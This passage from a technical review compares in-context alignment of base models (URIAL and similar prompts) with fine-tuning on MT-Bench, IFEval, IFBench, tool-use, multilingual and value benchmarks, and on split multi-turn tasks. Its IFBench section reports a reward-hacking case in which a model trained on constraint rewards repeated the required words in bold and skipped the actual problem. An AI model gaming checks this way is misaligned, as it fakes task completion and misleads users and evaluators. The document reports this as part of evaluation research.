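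The test on Mistral's instruct version is more informative, because that model can certainly handle a follow-up. URIAL lowered its second-turn score from 7.18 to 6.48, about twice the drop on the first turn. Repeated runs differed by less than a tenth of a point. With only URIAL's rules in the prompt, the second-turn score was 7.15, so the loss comes from the demonstrations.

The prompt's layout may explain this. URIAL's prompt already contains three unrelated queries, so the user's first question appears as the fourth and the follow-up as the fifth. Nothing marks the fifth as a continuation of the fourth, and every earlier query began a new subject. A model that continues this pattern is unlikely to refer back to its last answer when the user writes "Rewrite your previous response".

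The conversation itself can also serve as a demonstration. With URIAL's questions alone, the instruct model scored very low on the first turn, at 4.29, but rose to 6.06 on the second. Zhao and colleagues attribute the recovery to the first exchange, which had put one complete question and answer in the context.

Single-turn demonstrations don't always hurt, though. Hua and colleagues found that a set of three restyled answers, none of them a refusal, raised the second-turn score of Mistral 7B (version 0.1) from 5.44 with URIAL to 6.22, while the first-turn score dropped from 7.49 to 7.26. When they swapped one of the three for a refusal, the second-turn score was 5.76 or 5.51, depending on the styling. On Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, the set without a refusal changed second-turn scores by less than a tenth of a point. So the content of the demonstrations can matter as well as their number of turns,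 at least on one model.

### Two-turn demonstrations

Because URIAL's prompt has no follow-up turns, Zhao and colleagues tried adding some. They had GPT-4o write a follow-up question and an answer for existing demonstrations. In some prompts, they extended URIAL's three examples this way. In others, they left URIAL unchanged and added three or six two-turn examples built from SkillMix. Some of these prompts included a label, such as "Here are 3 multi-turn examples", to separate the two-turn examples from the single-turn ones.

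| Prompt | Mistral 7B (version 0.2) | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52, 5.68 | 6.25, 5.17 |
| URIAL | 6.99, 5.55 | 6.95, 5.31 |
| URIAL extended to two turns | 7.18, 5.68 | 7.31, 6.44 |
| URIAL plus three two-turn examples | 7.46, 5.88 | 7.21, 6.43 |
| The same, with a label | 7.20, 6.31 | 7.22, 6.71 |
| URIAL plus six two-turn examples | 7.18, 5.89 | 7.14, 6.26 |
| The same, with a label | 7.24, 5.78 | 6.89, 6.33 |

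On Llama-3.1-8B, adding a second turn to the same three demonstrations raised the second-turn score by 1.13 points without lowering the first-turn score. The same change had almost no effect on Mistral, whose score only returned to its unprompted level. Mistral needed the extra SkillMix examples and the label to reach 6.31. Six extra examples worked no better than three on either model.

The label's effect fits the layout explanation, because the label marks which exchanges belong together. But the evidence for the effect is thin. The label helped in three of the four comparisons and slightly hurt in the fourth, and each model's best result is the highest score among several prompts tested on the same 80 questions.

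### Fine-tuning on the same examples

A developer with a small set of good examples can put them in a model's prompt or fine-tune the model on them. Zhao and colleagues compared both methods using single-turn SkillMix examples. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B (version 0.2) and Llama-3.1-8B on between 3 and 4,000 examples. The prompts could hold about 50 examples for Mistral and 250 for Llama.

On the first turn, prompting and fine-tuning performed similarly. For Mistral, their scores were almost identical up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning continued to improve. For Llama, prompting did better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt.

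On the second turn, more training examples improved the fine-tuned models, while more demonstrations made the prompted models worse. The fine-tuned Mistral came close to its developer's own instruct version. None of the examples contained a follow-up, so the fine-tuned models had generalized to a situation their fine-tuning didn't cover.

A likely reason is that a fine-tuned model no longer needs its examples in the context. At the second turn, its context contains only the first exchange and the follow-up. The prompted model's context also contains a long list of unrelated exchanges before these, and their pattern may still influence its response.

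However, single-turn training doesn't always carry over to a second turn. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes an adapter, a small trained add-on whose influence can be adjusted when the model runs. The researchers trained it only on single-turn dialogues. Increasing its influence improved the first-turn MT-Bench score, but the second-turn score fell for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model they had first fine-tuned on multi-turn dialogues. This looks much like the effect of adding single-turn demonstrations to a prompt, although here the examples changed the weights.

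### Different results for the same Llama 2 models

Huang and colleagues also ran MT-Bench on Llama 2. They tested URIAL and, at each model size, the prompt that had done best in their single-question tests. They also fine-tuned the base models on two public datasets, the 1,000-example LIMA set and Alpaca, which has about 50,000 machine-written instructions with a single answer each.

| Llama 2 version | 7B | 13B | 70B |
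|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no prompt | 2.75, 1.74 | 2.96, 2.05 | 4.05, 2.88 |
| Base with URIAL | 4.39, 2.31 | 4.71, 2.78 | 6.34, 4.34 |
| Base with best single-question prompt | 4.10, 2.16 | 4.53, 2.66 | 6.45, 4.91 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA | 4.10, 2.61 | 4.86, 2.78 | 5.85, 3.50 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | 5.45, 2.59 | 5.95, 2.68 | 6.64, 3.03 |
| Chat model | 6.54, 4.88 | 6.71, 5.05 | 6.65, 5.98 |
| Chat model with system prompt | 5.54, 4.45 | 6.46, 4.81 | 6.61, 5.21 |

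The 70B model fine-tuned on Alpaca matched the chat model on the first turn, but on the second it scored about three points below the chat model and well below the same base model with URIAL. Zhao and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Part of the reason may be that Huang and colleagues cut the Alpaca training examples off at 512 tokens, which an MT-Bench conversation can easily exceed by the second turn. This can't be the whole explanation, because they allowed 4,096 tokens for LIMA and those models did poorly too. The two papers also used different base models, training methods and data. Training on single-turn examples can therefore carry over to a second turn, but whether it does depends on details that nobody has identified.

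The papers' results for URIAL itself also differ. At 7B, it scores 2.00 points below the chat model on the second turn in Zhao's comparison and 2.57 below in Huang's. At 70B, the gap is 0.42 points in Zhao's comparison and 1.64 in Huang's. Zhao's figures suggest that a large base model with three demonstrations nearly matches the chat model on a follow-up, but Huang's suggest that it doesn't.

A stricter judge would explain some of this. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge changes, and Huang and colleagues don't name their MT-Bench judge. Their second-turn scores for the chat models are about one point lower than Zhao's at both sizes, which is consistent with a uniformly harsher judge. But their scores for the prompted models are lower by 1.60 points at 7B and 2.27 at 70B. Such a judge would lower the scores of both kinds of model equally and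 leave the prompted models' shortfall unchanged.

A newer judge does not necessarily give such low scores either. Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and reported a second-turn score of 3.91 for Llama-2-7B with URIAL, the same as AI2's and above Huang's 2.31.

The missing points must come mostly from something that affects prompted base models more than chat models, and decoding is the best candidate. Zhao and colleagues applied a repetition penalty of 1.15 to base models only, while Huang and colleagues don't mention using one. Base models are more sensitive to such settings than chat models, and by the second turn the context includes their own first reply, which they can repeat. This explanation fits the pattern, but nobody has checked it by rerunning Huang's test with the penalty.

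Compression might explain part of the difference between the papers at 70B, where they differ most. Huang and colleagues stored the 70B model's weights in 4 bits each to save memory, which slightly degrades a model. Compression can't explain the difference at 7B, though, and the Mixtral model in Zhao's comparison had the highest second-turn score of any prompted model there, even though it was also compressed to 4 bits.

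The choice of comparison affects the size of the shortfall about as much as any of these factors. In Huang's results for 70B, the shortfall is 1.64 between URIAL and the chat model alone. It falls to 1.07 with the better of the two prompts, and to 0.30 if the chat model is also given a system prompt, which lowered the chat model's score. The papers agree that prompted base models do worse than chat models on a second turn, but how much worse depends on choices that have little to do with the models' abilities. A figure like 0.42 or 1.64 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing those choices.

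### Missing ability or missing demonstrations

A prompted base model could do badly on the second turn because it can't conduct a conversation without further training, or because its prompt contains no multi-turn examples. Several of these results suggest that the prompt is the cause. URIAL's demonstrations made even a fine-tuned model worse at follow-ups, stronger base models sometimes scored lower than weaker ones, and two-turn demonstrations helped.

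With ordinary URIAL, Llama-3.1-8B scores 1.32 points below its chat version on the first turn and 2.42 below on the second, so the gap widens by 1.10 points. With the best two-turn prompt, the gap is 1.05 on the first turn and 1.02 on the second, so it no longer widens. For Mistral (version 0.2), the gaps with the best two-turn prompt are 0.86 and 0.90, so its gap no longer widens much either.

A gap of about one point remains on both turns. Two-turn demonstrations didn't close it, and it may reflect abilities that a prompt can't easily supply. The similarity between the turns is probably a little overstated, because these were the best of several prompts. When Zhao and colleagues only extended URIAL's own examples, Llama still lost an extra 0.33 on the second turn and Mistral an extra 0.65. Even so, missing demonstrations probably explain most of the extra second-turn shortfall on Llama-3.1-8B,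 and perhaps on Mistral.

It isn't clear whether this holds for the models with the largest shortfalls, because Zhao and colleagues tried two-turn demonstrations only on the two small models. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4-Base lost far more on the second turn, and testing them with a few two-turn examples would be inexpensive and informative.

The fine-tuning results don't contradict this account. They suggest that the harm in the prompted case may come more from having so many single-turn examples than from having no two-turn ones.

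### What 80 two-turn conversations cannot show

Small differences on MT-Bench aren't reliable evidence. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, which is plausible on this scale, an average over 80 questions has a standard error of

$$\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{80}} \approx 0.28$$

Running two models on the same questions reduces the uncertainty in their difference somewhat, but differences of two or three tenths could easily disappear with another 80 questions. The fall from 5.68 to 5.55 on Mistral is smaller than that, while Llama-3-70B's shortfall of 3.42 is far larger. Scores for a single category are even less certain, because each category has only ten questions per turn.

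The benchmark also can't separate a bad second reply from the effects of a bad first one, because each model has to build on its own first reply and the judge reads the whole conversation. Giving every model the same first exchange would separate the two, but none of these comparisons did this.

A second turn shows little about whether a model keeps following guidance. In the Hawaii item, the rule about the letter A is in the message the model is answering, and the conversation ends after the model replies. The item tests whether the model can use an earlier reply and obey a new instruction. MT-Bench therefore can't measure persistence, and a model with a perfect score could still stop following every rule one turn later.

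The benchmark is close to saturated for chat models. GPT-4 averaged 8.99 in 2023, and the chat version of Llama-3-70B reached 8.74 in 2024, with a perfect 10.00 in the humanities. Today's much stronger chat models can gain at most about another point. Prompted base models with second-turn scores around 5 still have plenty of room to improve, but because chat models are near the maximum score, the measured gap between the two could understate the real one.

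The newest second-turn test of prompted base models appears to be Hua's, from February 2025, which covers three models from 2023 and early 2024. There seem to be no published scores of this kind for base models released in 2025 or 2026. Results for newer models could well differ, because a base model pretrained on many assistant conversations may need less help to recognise a follow-up.

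## Tests on other kinds of instruction: facts, tools, format rules, languages and values

Besides asking follow-up questions, users make other requests that differ from URIAL's demonstrations, such as asking for a single fact, a call to a software tool, a reply without commas or an answer in Basque. Huang and colleagues tested the first three kinds of request on Llama 2, using the same prompts and fine-tuned models as in their MT-Bench comparison. Other researchers have tested more languages, smaller models and prompts that ask for several values at once.

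### Factual questions

Huang and colleagues tested factual knowledge with 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. They counted a reply as correct if the right answer appeared in its first sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct replies.

| Llama 2 version | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no prompt | 30.7 | 36.3 | 42.2 |
| Base with URIAL | 27.5 | 30.2 | 34.3 |
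| Base with best single-question prompt | 17.8 | 32.5 | 33.4 |
| Chat model | 18.6 | 21.8 | 29.4 |
| Chat model with system prompt | 10.2 | 15.8 | 18.0 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that prompting and fine-tuning both reduce a model's ability to use what it knows, and that prompting does less damage. But the scoring rule, which counts only the first sentence, could produce this pattern without any loss of knowledge. As they point out, a base model gets full credit for a correct first sentence even if it rambles afterwards. A model that copies URIAL's polite openings may use its first sentence to greet the user or restate the question, so a correct answer in the second sentence counts as wrong.

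Two comparisons in the table suggest that the form of the reply matters a great deal. At 7B, the two prompts differ only in their Markdown symbols, yet one scores 27.5% and the other 17.8%. At 70B, adding a system prompt to the chat model lowers its score from 29.4% to 18.0%. Neither change affects the weights, so the model knows the same facts in both cases. (The system prompt does tell the model not to share false information, so it may also make the model less willing to guess.)

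The figures therefore don't measure how much knowledge a prompted model can use. Searching the whole reply wouldn't be a fair test either, because a long reply could get credit by naming several candidates. A judge that compared the model's final answer with the correct one would be better. Until someone tries that, the eight-point gap between the bare 70B model and URIAL could be mostly due to polite wording.

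### Tool use

T-Eval, the tool-use benchmark, scores six skills separately. They are producing output in the required format ("instruct"), planning a series of steps, reasoning about the next step, choosing a tool ("retrieve"), filling in its inputs ("understand") and judging the result ("review"). These are the scores out of 100 for the 70B models:

| Skill | Base with URIAL | Base with best single-question prompt | Fine-tuned on LIMA | Fine-tuned on Alpaca | Chat model |
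|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 42.2 | 90.7 | 15.8 | 98.7 | 39.5 |
| Plan | 41.0 | 52.3 | 58.4 | 69.9 | 55.8 |
| Reason | 47.6 | 44.5 | 15.4 | 11.2 | 35.3 |
| Retrieve | 68.0 | 58.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 39.5 |
| Understand | 31.2 | 42.7 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Review | 51.5 | 58.8 | 13.4 | 70.1 | 66.0 |
| Overall | 46.9 | 57.9 | 17.6 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

The best prompted model leads the chat model by 16.6 points overall, although the chat model is better at planning and reviewing. It's surprising that three demonstrations about everyday questions help with tools. Perhaps the prompt gets the model to answer in an orderly way without changing its abilities. The models fine-tuned on LIMA and Alpaca almost never chose the right tool, probably because their output was in an unusable form. With URIAL, the same base model chose the right tool 68% of the time.

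Huang and colleagues used only 100 samples, so a score near 50 has a standard error of about five points. A lead of 16.6 is unlikely to be chance, but ordinary URIAL's lead of 5.6 could be. The format score also varies widely with the prompt. At 70B, the format score accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the two prompts. At 13B, the order reverses, with URIAL scoring 75.5 on format and the other prompt 22.0. At 7B, the chat model scores about the same as the better prompt (31.1 against 30.8).

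The chat models in this comparison date from 2023. Declan Jackson of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis told Ai2 (2026) that developers now invest heavily in fine-tuning for coding and tool use. A prompted base model would probably not beat a current chat model with tools.

### How IFEval checks format rules

A Google team, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), introduced the third test, IFEval, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. (A different Zhou led *LIMA*.) They wanted a measure that needed neither human raters nor an LLM judge, so they chose 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as a word limit, a list of forbidden words, all lowercase letters, valid JSON or a fixed closing phrase.

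To build the test, they attached one to three random constraints to ordinary requests. They used a language model to find illogical combinations and reword the rest, then edited the results by hand. The final set has 541 prompts.

IFEval reports a prompt-level score, the share of prompts for which the reply meets every constraint, and an instruction-level score, the share of all constraints met. Each has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it, while loose scoring also checks edited copies, because a reply can fail for trivial reasons. In an example from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), a reply with "Sure, here is the answer:" before correct JSON fails the strict test but passes the loose one.

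There are three possible edits, which are to delete the asterisks used for bold and italics, delete the first line, and delete the last line. Applying or skipping each one gives eight versions of a reply r. If s(r, c) is 1 when r meets constraint c and 0 when it doesn't, the loose score is the best result among these versions:

$$s_{\text{loose}}(r, c) = \max_{1 \le t \le 8} s(T_t(r), c)$$

Suppose a user asks for three sources of renewable energy, in at least 25 words and without commas. The model's first line is "Hello, and thank you for asking!" The second is "Solar power comes from sunlight. Wind power comes from moving air. Hydropower comes from flowing rivers." The third is "I hope it helps!" The reply has 26 words and one comma.

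| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25 words | met | met |
| No commas | not met | met |
| Instruction-level score | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Prompt-level score | 0 | 1 |

Deleting the first line removes the comma, so the reply passes the second constraint under loose scoring. But that version has only 20 words, too few for the first constraint. The formula takes the best version for each constraint separately, so the reply gets full marks even though no single version meets both. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that loose scoring can pass replies that break a rule, and treat it as a complement to the strict score.

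In their own tests, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the strict prompt-level measure and 83.6% on the strict instruction-level one. Google's PaLM 2 S scored 43.1% and 55.8%.

### Why URIAL doesn't help with format rules

Huang and colleagues averaged the four scores for each Llama 2 model:

| Llama 2 version | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no prompt | 26.5 | 30.0 | 30.9 |
| Base with URIAL | 20.6 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
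| Fine-tuned on LIMA | 21.3 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | 27.4 | 35.6 | 43.5 |
| Chat model | 41.5 | 44.3 | 45.5 |

The 7B base model follows fewer rules with URIAL than with no prompt, and the chat model follows about twice as many as the base model with URIAL. The 13B results are similar. At 70B, URIAL makes no difference, and the base model scores only 33.9 with the better of the two prompts. Even the 7B chat model does better than any prompted base model.

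Part of the bare model's score is probably accidental. When it repeats the question, its reply contains any keywords the user wanted, and when it rambles, it easily meets a minimum length. The programs check only the constraints, so a useless reply can pass. URIAL may lower the score partly by stopping this behaviour. If so, the harm is smaller than the drop suggests. Huang and colleagues didn't break the scores down by type of constraint, which would have helped to show whether this is happening.

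Another possible cause is that URIAL's style conflicts with IFEval's rules. URIAL's answers contain greetings, capital letters, commas and numbered lists, while IFEval may require a reply entirely in lowercase or a set number of bullets marked with asterisks. A model that ends with "I hope it helps!" also breaks any rule that specifies the closing words. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by changing the style of the demonstrations.

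The difference between strict and loose scores gives some indirect evidence of whether greetings and sign-offs cause URIAL's failures. Loose scoring can delete these lines, so it should accept many more of URIAL's replies if they were the main problem. At 7B, URIAL's prompt-level score rises only from 14.2% (strict) to 17.6% (loose), while the bare model's rises from 17.9% to 24.0% and the chat model's from 29.8% to 40.5%. So separate opening and closing lines don't explain most of URIAL's failures. Lists, capital letters or a greeting on the same line as the answer could still be responsible, since loose scoring wouldn't fix those.

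A comparison with LIMA suggests a broader explanation, which is that URIAL and LIMA both show a model few kinds of instruction. None of URIAL's three questions, for example, includes a format rule. Fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples gives almost exactly the same scores as URIAL at all three sizes, even though those examples don't share URIAL's fixed style and aren't in the context when the model answers. Fine-tuning on Alpaca's far larger set of instructions gives much higher scores.

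*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), a study of training data selection, supports this. Fine-tuning on small, high-quality subsets of a training set improved models' results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full set remained best on IFEval. Following arbitrary rules seems to require practice with many kinds of rule, which would also explain why Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about a megabyte of added information to get the best IFEval scores from base models.

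### IFBench and unfamiliar rules

By 2025, IFEval had become too easy for chat models. Some with only two billion parameters scored above 80%, and many developers were training on examples built from IFEval's 25 types of constraint. A high score could therefore mean that a model had learned little beyond those types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether this was the case.

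IFBench has 300 prompts with 58 new types of constraint. One requires the reply to contain two statements for every question, and another requires it to use every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). The requests come from unreleased conversations between real users and chatbots, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. In another version, the rule is given in a later message, as a request to rewrite an earlier reply.

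When IFBench appeared, leading chat models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Overfitting alone doesn't explain this gap, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints. One of their training experiments gives clearer evidence of overfitting. They trained a model on the same rules as the test but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the test's range, so even changing the numbers can reduce the benefit of training.

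They also trained models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each constraint met. An earlier version of Tülu 3 rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, whose constraints had not appeared in training. But a judge that ignored the constraints rated the model's replies lower after training than before. In one extreme case, the user set a word problem about a flower shop and listed some words to include, and the model repeated those words in bold without attempting the problem. Programmatic checkers can't detect this kind of failure, so evaluations need to score how well a model does the task as well as whether it follows the rules.

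Current chat models do much better on IFBench. In May 2026, Ai2 reported 82.9% for Grok 4.20, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus 4.7 ranked near the top on general ability. Jackson's explanation is that training models for code and tools rarely makes them better at following complex instructions.

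Ai2 wrote at the time that IFBench had not yet saturated. About five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its general index, saying it no longer separated the leading models well enough. The top result on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page is now 83.3%, from Grok 4.3.

There seem to be no IFBench scores for prompted base models. Pyatkin and colleagues left base models out because they have no chat template, the standard layout for marking who is speaking. URIAL's prompt supplies such a layout, so it would be easy to run IFBench on base models with it. The results would show whether newer base models follow format rules better than Llama 2 did.

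### Other languages and smaller models

URIAL's demonstrations are in English, as are most public fine-tuning examples. A prompt that worked well in other languages would be useful, because translating three demonstrations takes much less work than translating thousands. Ponce and Etchegoyhen tested this in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*.

They machine-translated just-eval-instruct into Spanish and French, and native speakers corrected the translations. They used an existing version for Basque and also translated URIAL's demonstrations. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and EuroLLM 9B in English, Spanish and French. In Basque, they tested Latxa 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to the language. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5. The averages below cover five qualities and leave out safety.

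| | English | Spanish | French | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no demonstrations | 3.62 | 3.19 | 3.08 | 2.98 |
| Base with URIAL | 4.06 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 3.99 |
| Fine-tuned | 4.45 | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4.57 |

URIAL helps in all four languages but scores lower than fine-tuning in each. It trails by 0.39 points in English and by about half a point in Spanish and French. URIAL's English average is 4.06 across EuroLLM (4.27) and Llama (3.85), and its averages in Spanish and French are only about 0.12 lower. One sentence in the paper gives the English average as 4.27, which is EuroLLM's score alone and makes the loss in other languages look larger.

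The URIAL prompt is good at keeping the model in the user's language. In Spanish and French, the judge scored language consistency at 4.39 without demonstrations, 4.87 with URIAL and 4.94 for fine-tuned models. In Basque, URIAL and fine-tuning scored close to each other on language and safety, and differed most on depth (3.55 for URIAL and 4.44 for fine-tuning). So the demonstrations help more with language and safety than with depth.

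Safety was less dependable. Llama 3.1 with URIAL scored 4.79 on harmful requests in English but 3.69 in Spanish, a drop that testing only in English would have missed. The fine-tuned model scored 4.93 in Spanish. Llama with URIAL scored 4.88 in French, and EuroLLM scored 4.82 in Spanish, so the weakness doesn't affect all translated prompts or all models in Spanish. When Ponce and Etchegoyhen increased the number of demonstrations from three to 12, a third of them about safety, Llama's Spanish score rose to 4.85, but the longer prompts made it somewhat less consistent in staying in Spanish.

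Ponce and Etchegoyhen also tested two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and EuroLLM 1.7B, in English. The models averaged 1.83 without demonstrations, 2.83 with URIAL and 3.74 after fine-tuning. URIAL therefore trailed fine-tuning by 0.91, more than twice the gap for larger models. Most of this gap comes from Llama, which scored 2.70 with URIAL and 4.20 after fine-tuning. EuroLLM scored 2.96 and 3.28.

The researchers also counted unusable replies. Without demonstrations, the small Llama model wrote unrequested computer code in 19.0% of cases, and URIAL's demonstrations cut this to 0.2%. But they evidently didn't teach the model when to stop, because the share of replies that hit the length limit rose from 4.75% to 13.4%. None of the fine-tuned version's replies hit the limit.

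### Several values at once

A system prompt may also ask for conflicting qualities, such as respect for tradition and a taste for novelty. In *PICACO*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether chat models can satisfy several values at once. Their results apply to fine-tuned models given guidance in context, not to base models.

They used five sets of values. One has four kinds of helpfulness, another has four kinds of harmlessness, and a third combines all eight. The other two draw on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The "Confucian" set contains benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, and the "modern liberal" set contains universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation. Each set had 800 test prompts, and GPT-4o scored from 1 to 5 how well the replies reflected the values.

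PICACO is also the name of their method, which searches for a better instruction without changing the model. It works with 50 sample requests and repeats two steps up to ten times. In the first step, the model answers the requests under the current instruction, and the program keeps the best replies. In the second, it looks for a new instruction that makes those replies more likely. The ranking of a reply y to a request x depends on this score:

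$$\beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log q(v_k \mid x, y) \;-\; \log q(s \mid x, y)$$

The first term measures how well the reply expresses each of the K values, as rated by GPT-4o-mini. The second lowers the score if the reply copies wording from s, a sample text that illustrates the values. The number β sets the balance between the two. The logarithms favor replies that express every value to some extent. For example, two ratings of 0.5 have a product of 0.25, while ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum but a product of only 0.09.

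The table compares PICACO with four alternatives: no guidance, a plain instruction to follow the values, a hand-written URIAL-style prompt with demonstrations, and OPRO, an earlier method that also searches for instructions. The Llama model is the fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Guidance | GPT-3.5, Confucian | GPT-3.5, liberal | GPT-3.5, helpful and harmless | Llama, Confucian | Llama, liberal | Llama, helpful and harmless |
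|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.41 | 2.66 | 3.89 | 3.29 | 2.67 | 3.98 |
| Plain instruction | 3.31 | 2.73 | 4.08 | 3.16 | 2.65 | 3.98 |
| URIAL | 3.62 | 3.03 | 4.10 | 3.53 | 3.03 | 4.09 |
| OPRO | 3.71 | 2.96 | 4.29 | 3.44 | 2.93 | 4.11 |
| PICACO | 3.79 | 3.14 | 4.26 | 3.47 | 2.99 | 4.11 |

Simply telling the model which values to follow does little, and it lowers the Confucian score for both models. This may be because some replies just named the values and said something generic about them. Because of such replies, Jiang and colleagues reduced the scores of irrelevant replies in the Confucian and liberal sets. Scores also tended to fall as the number of values rose from two to eight, though less so with PICACO.

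PICACO is among the best methods throughout, but its lead is small. On Llama, the hand-written prompt beats it on both Schwartz sets. PICACO's search also uses ratings from GPT-4o-mini, which is closely related to the judge model, so it could have favored prompts that produce the kind of responses those models rate highly. Jiang and colleagues changed the rater in one test and the judge in another, and PICACO mostly kept its advantage.

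A smaller test used 72 prompts from another benchmark, including creative writing and replies to online threads. With GPT-3.5, URIAL's Confucian score was 2.65, well below the 3.49 the model scored with no guidance. Its liberal score was also lower than the unguided model's, while PICACO scored slightly higher than the unguided model on both. URIAL's demonstrations had helped with familiar requests but apparently did harm when the task changed. With o4-mini, a stronger reasoning model, the plain instruction worked much better than with the other two models, so combining values may become easier as models improve.

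### Which instructions suit in-context alignment

For base models, a short prompt works well when the model already has the content and needs to be shown what a reply looks like, most clearly for open questions in a well-supported language. It works worst for format rules, because each rule requires something the demonstrations don't show. The finding about format rules is also the best supported of those about task types, since it rests on 541 prompts, programmatic scoring and a large gap from the chat model at every size. However, it comes from a single family of models released in 2023.

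The evidence on languages is fairly good for models of eight or nine billion parameters, although safety needs a separate check in each language. The tool-use advantage is more doubtful because it depends on a small sample and on the choice of prompt. The factual scores can't support a ranking until someone separates knowledge from politeness. On values, demonstrations can help chat models with familiar kinds of request, but the 72-prompt test suggests that the benefit may not carry over to new ones.

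## Experiments that give the same task in one turn and in several

A low score on a multi-turn test may only mean that the task is hard. On MT-Bench, the second question differs from the first, so a lower score on it could be due to either the question or the conversation. Researchers can separate these causes by giving a model the same task twice, once in a single message and once over several turns. From here on, the models are chat models, not prompted base models.

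### Splitting an instruction into pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took instructions from single-turn benchmarks and cut each one into pieces. One is a maths problem that asks how long Jay needs to reach 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready. Later messages add, one at a time, the fight with his sister, his hourly rate, the target and the melting rate.

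The correct answer is five hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only a net 12 an hour. Before the user mentions the melting in the last message, the obvious answer is three hours. A model that has already given that answer must then change it.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation, so a model that asks how fast Jay works will probably get that piece next. With separate prompts, GPT-4o-mini also checks whether a reply contains a complete answer and extracts that answer for scoring. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out. The model's instructions don't mention that details will arrive gradually, and its earlier replies stay in the context.

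Each conversation gets the score of its best answer. A model has up to five chances at the split snowball problem but only one at the full version, so the test probably understates the loss from splitting the problem.

Laban and colleagues compared the split version with two single-message controls. The first gives the model the original instruction, which shows whether a low score on the split version could simply mean that the task is too hard. The second gives it all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. If splitting and rewording the instruction had lost something important, the score would fall on this control too.

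The list can't catch every problem with wording, because the simulated user rephrases each piece again during the conversation. The researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand for such mistakes. The user had revealed exactly one complete piece in 96% of its messages, and errors of any kind spoiled only about 2% of the conversations. (Whether a simulated user behaves like a real person is a separate question.)

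### How much the models lose

The experiment covered 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were six tasks with about 100 instructions each, and ten runs of every version, which made more than 200,000 conversations. GPT-4o's scores out of 100 are fairly typical:

| Task | Full instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
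| Database queries | 93.6 | 91.7 | 42.3 |
| Calls to software tools | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 |
| Maths problems | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 |
| Table captions | 42.1 | 32.2 | 20.5 |
| Summaries with citations | 23.9 | 23.9 | 10.6 |

On average, models kept 95.1% of their full-instruction score when they got all the pieces at once, but only 61% when they got one piece per turn, so rewording explains little of the loss. Better models didn't keep a much larger share of their score. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% and Llama-3.1-8B kept 62.5%.

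The paper's main result, a 39% loss, is a relative loss averaged over models and tasks. The caption of the opening figure gave 35% in the May 2025 version, but gives 39% in the conference version (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026).

The introduction to both versions describes an absolute loss of 25 points, from 90% to 65%. These round numbers are closer to what strong models such as GPT-4o scored on maths than to the averages for all six tasks, which fall from about 66 to about 40. The fall in the six-task averages is a relative loss of 39%, compared with only 28% for the introduction's numbers, so 39% is the better figure to cite.

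### Aptitude and unreliability

A model that averages 60 may solve six tasks every time and four never, or it may solve most tasks on some attempts and not on others. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction N = 10 times and computed three numbers from the set of scores S:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

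P is the average score. A, the aptitude, is roughly how well the model does in its best runs. U, the unreliability, is the distance between its best and worst runs. The researchers then averaged each number over all instructions. Their own illustration uses ten tasks that a model either passes (100) or fails (0):

| Results over ten runs of each task | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks always solved, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
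| Six tasks always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Nine tasks solved in six or seven runs, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The last two rows have the same average. In the middle row the model can no longer do three of the tasks, while in the bottom row it can still do all nine but often fails.

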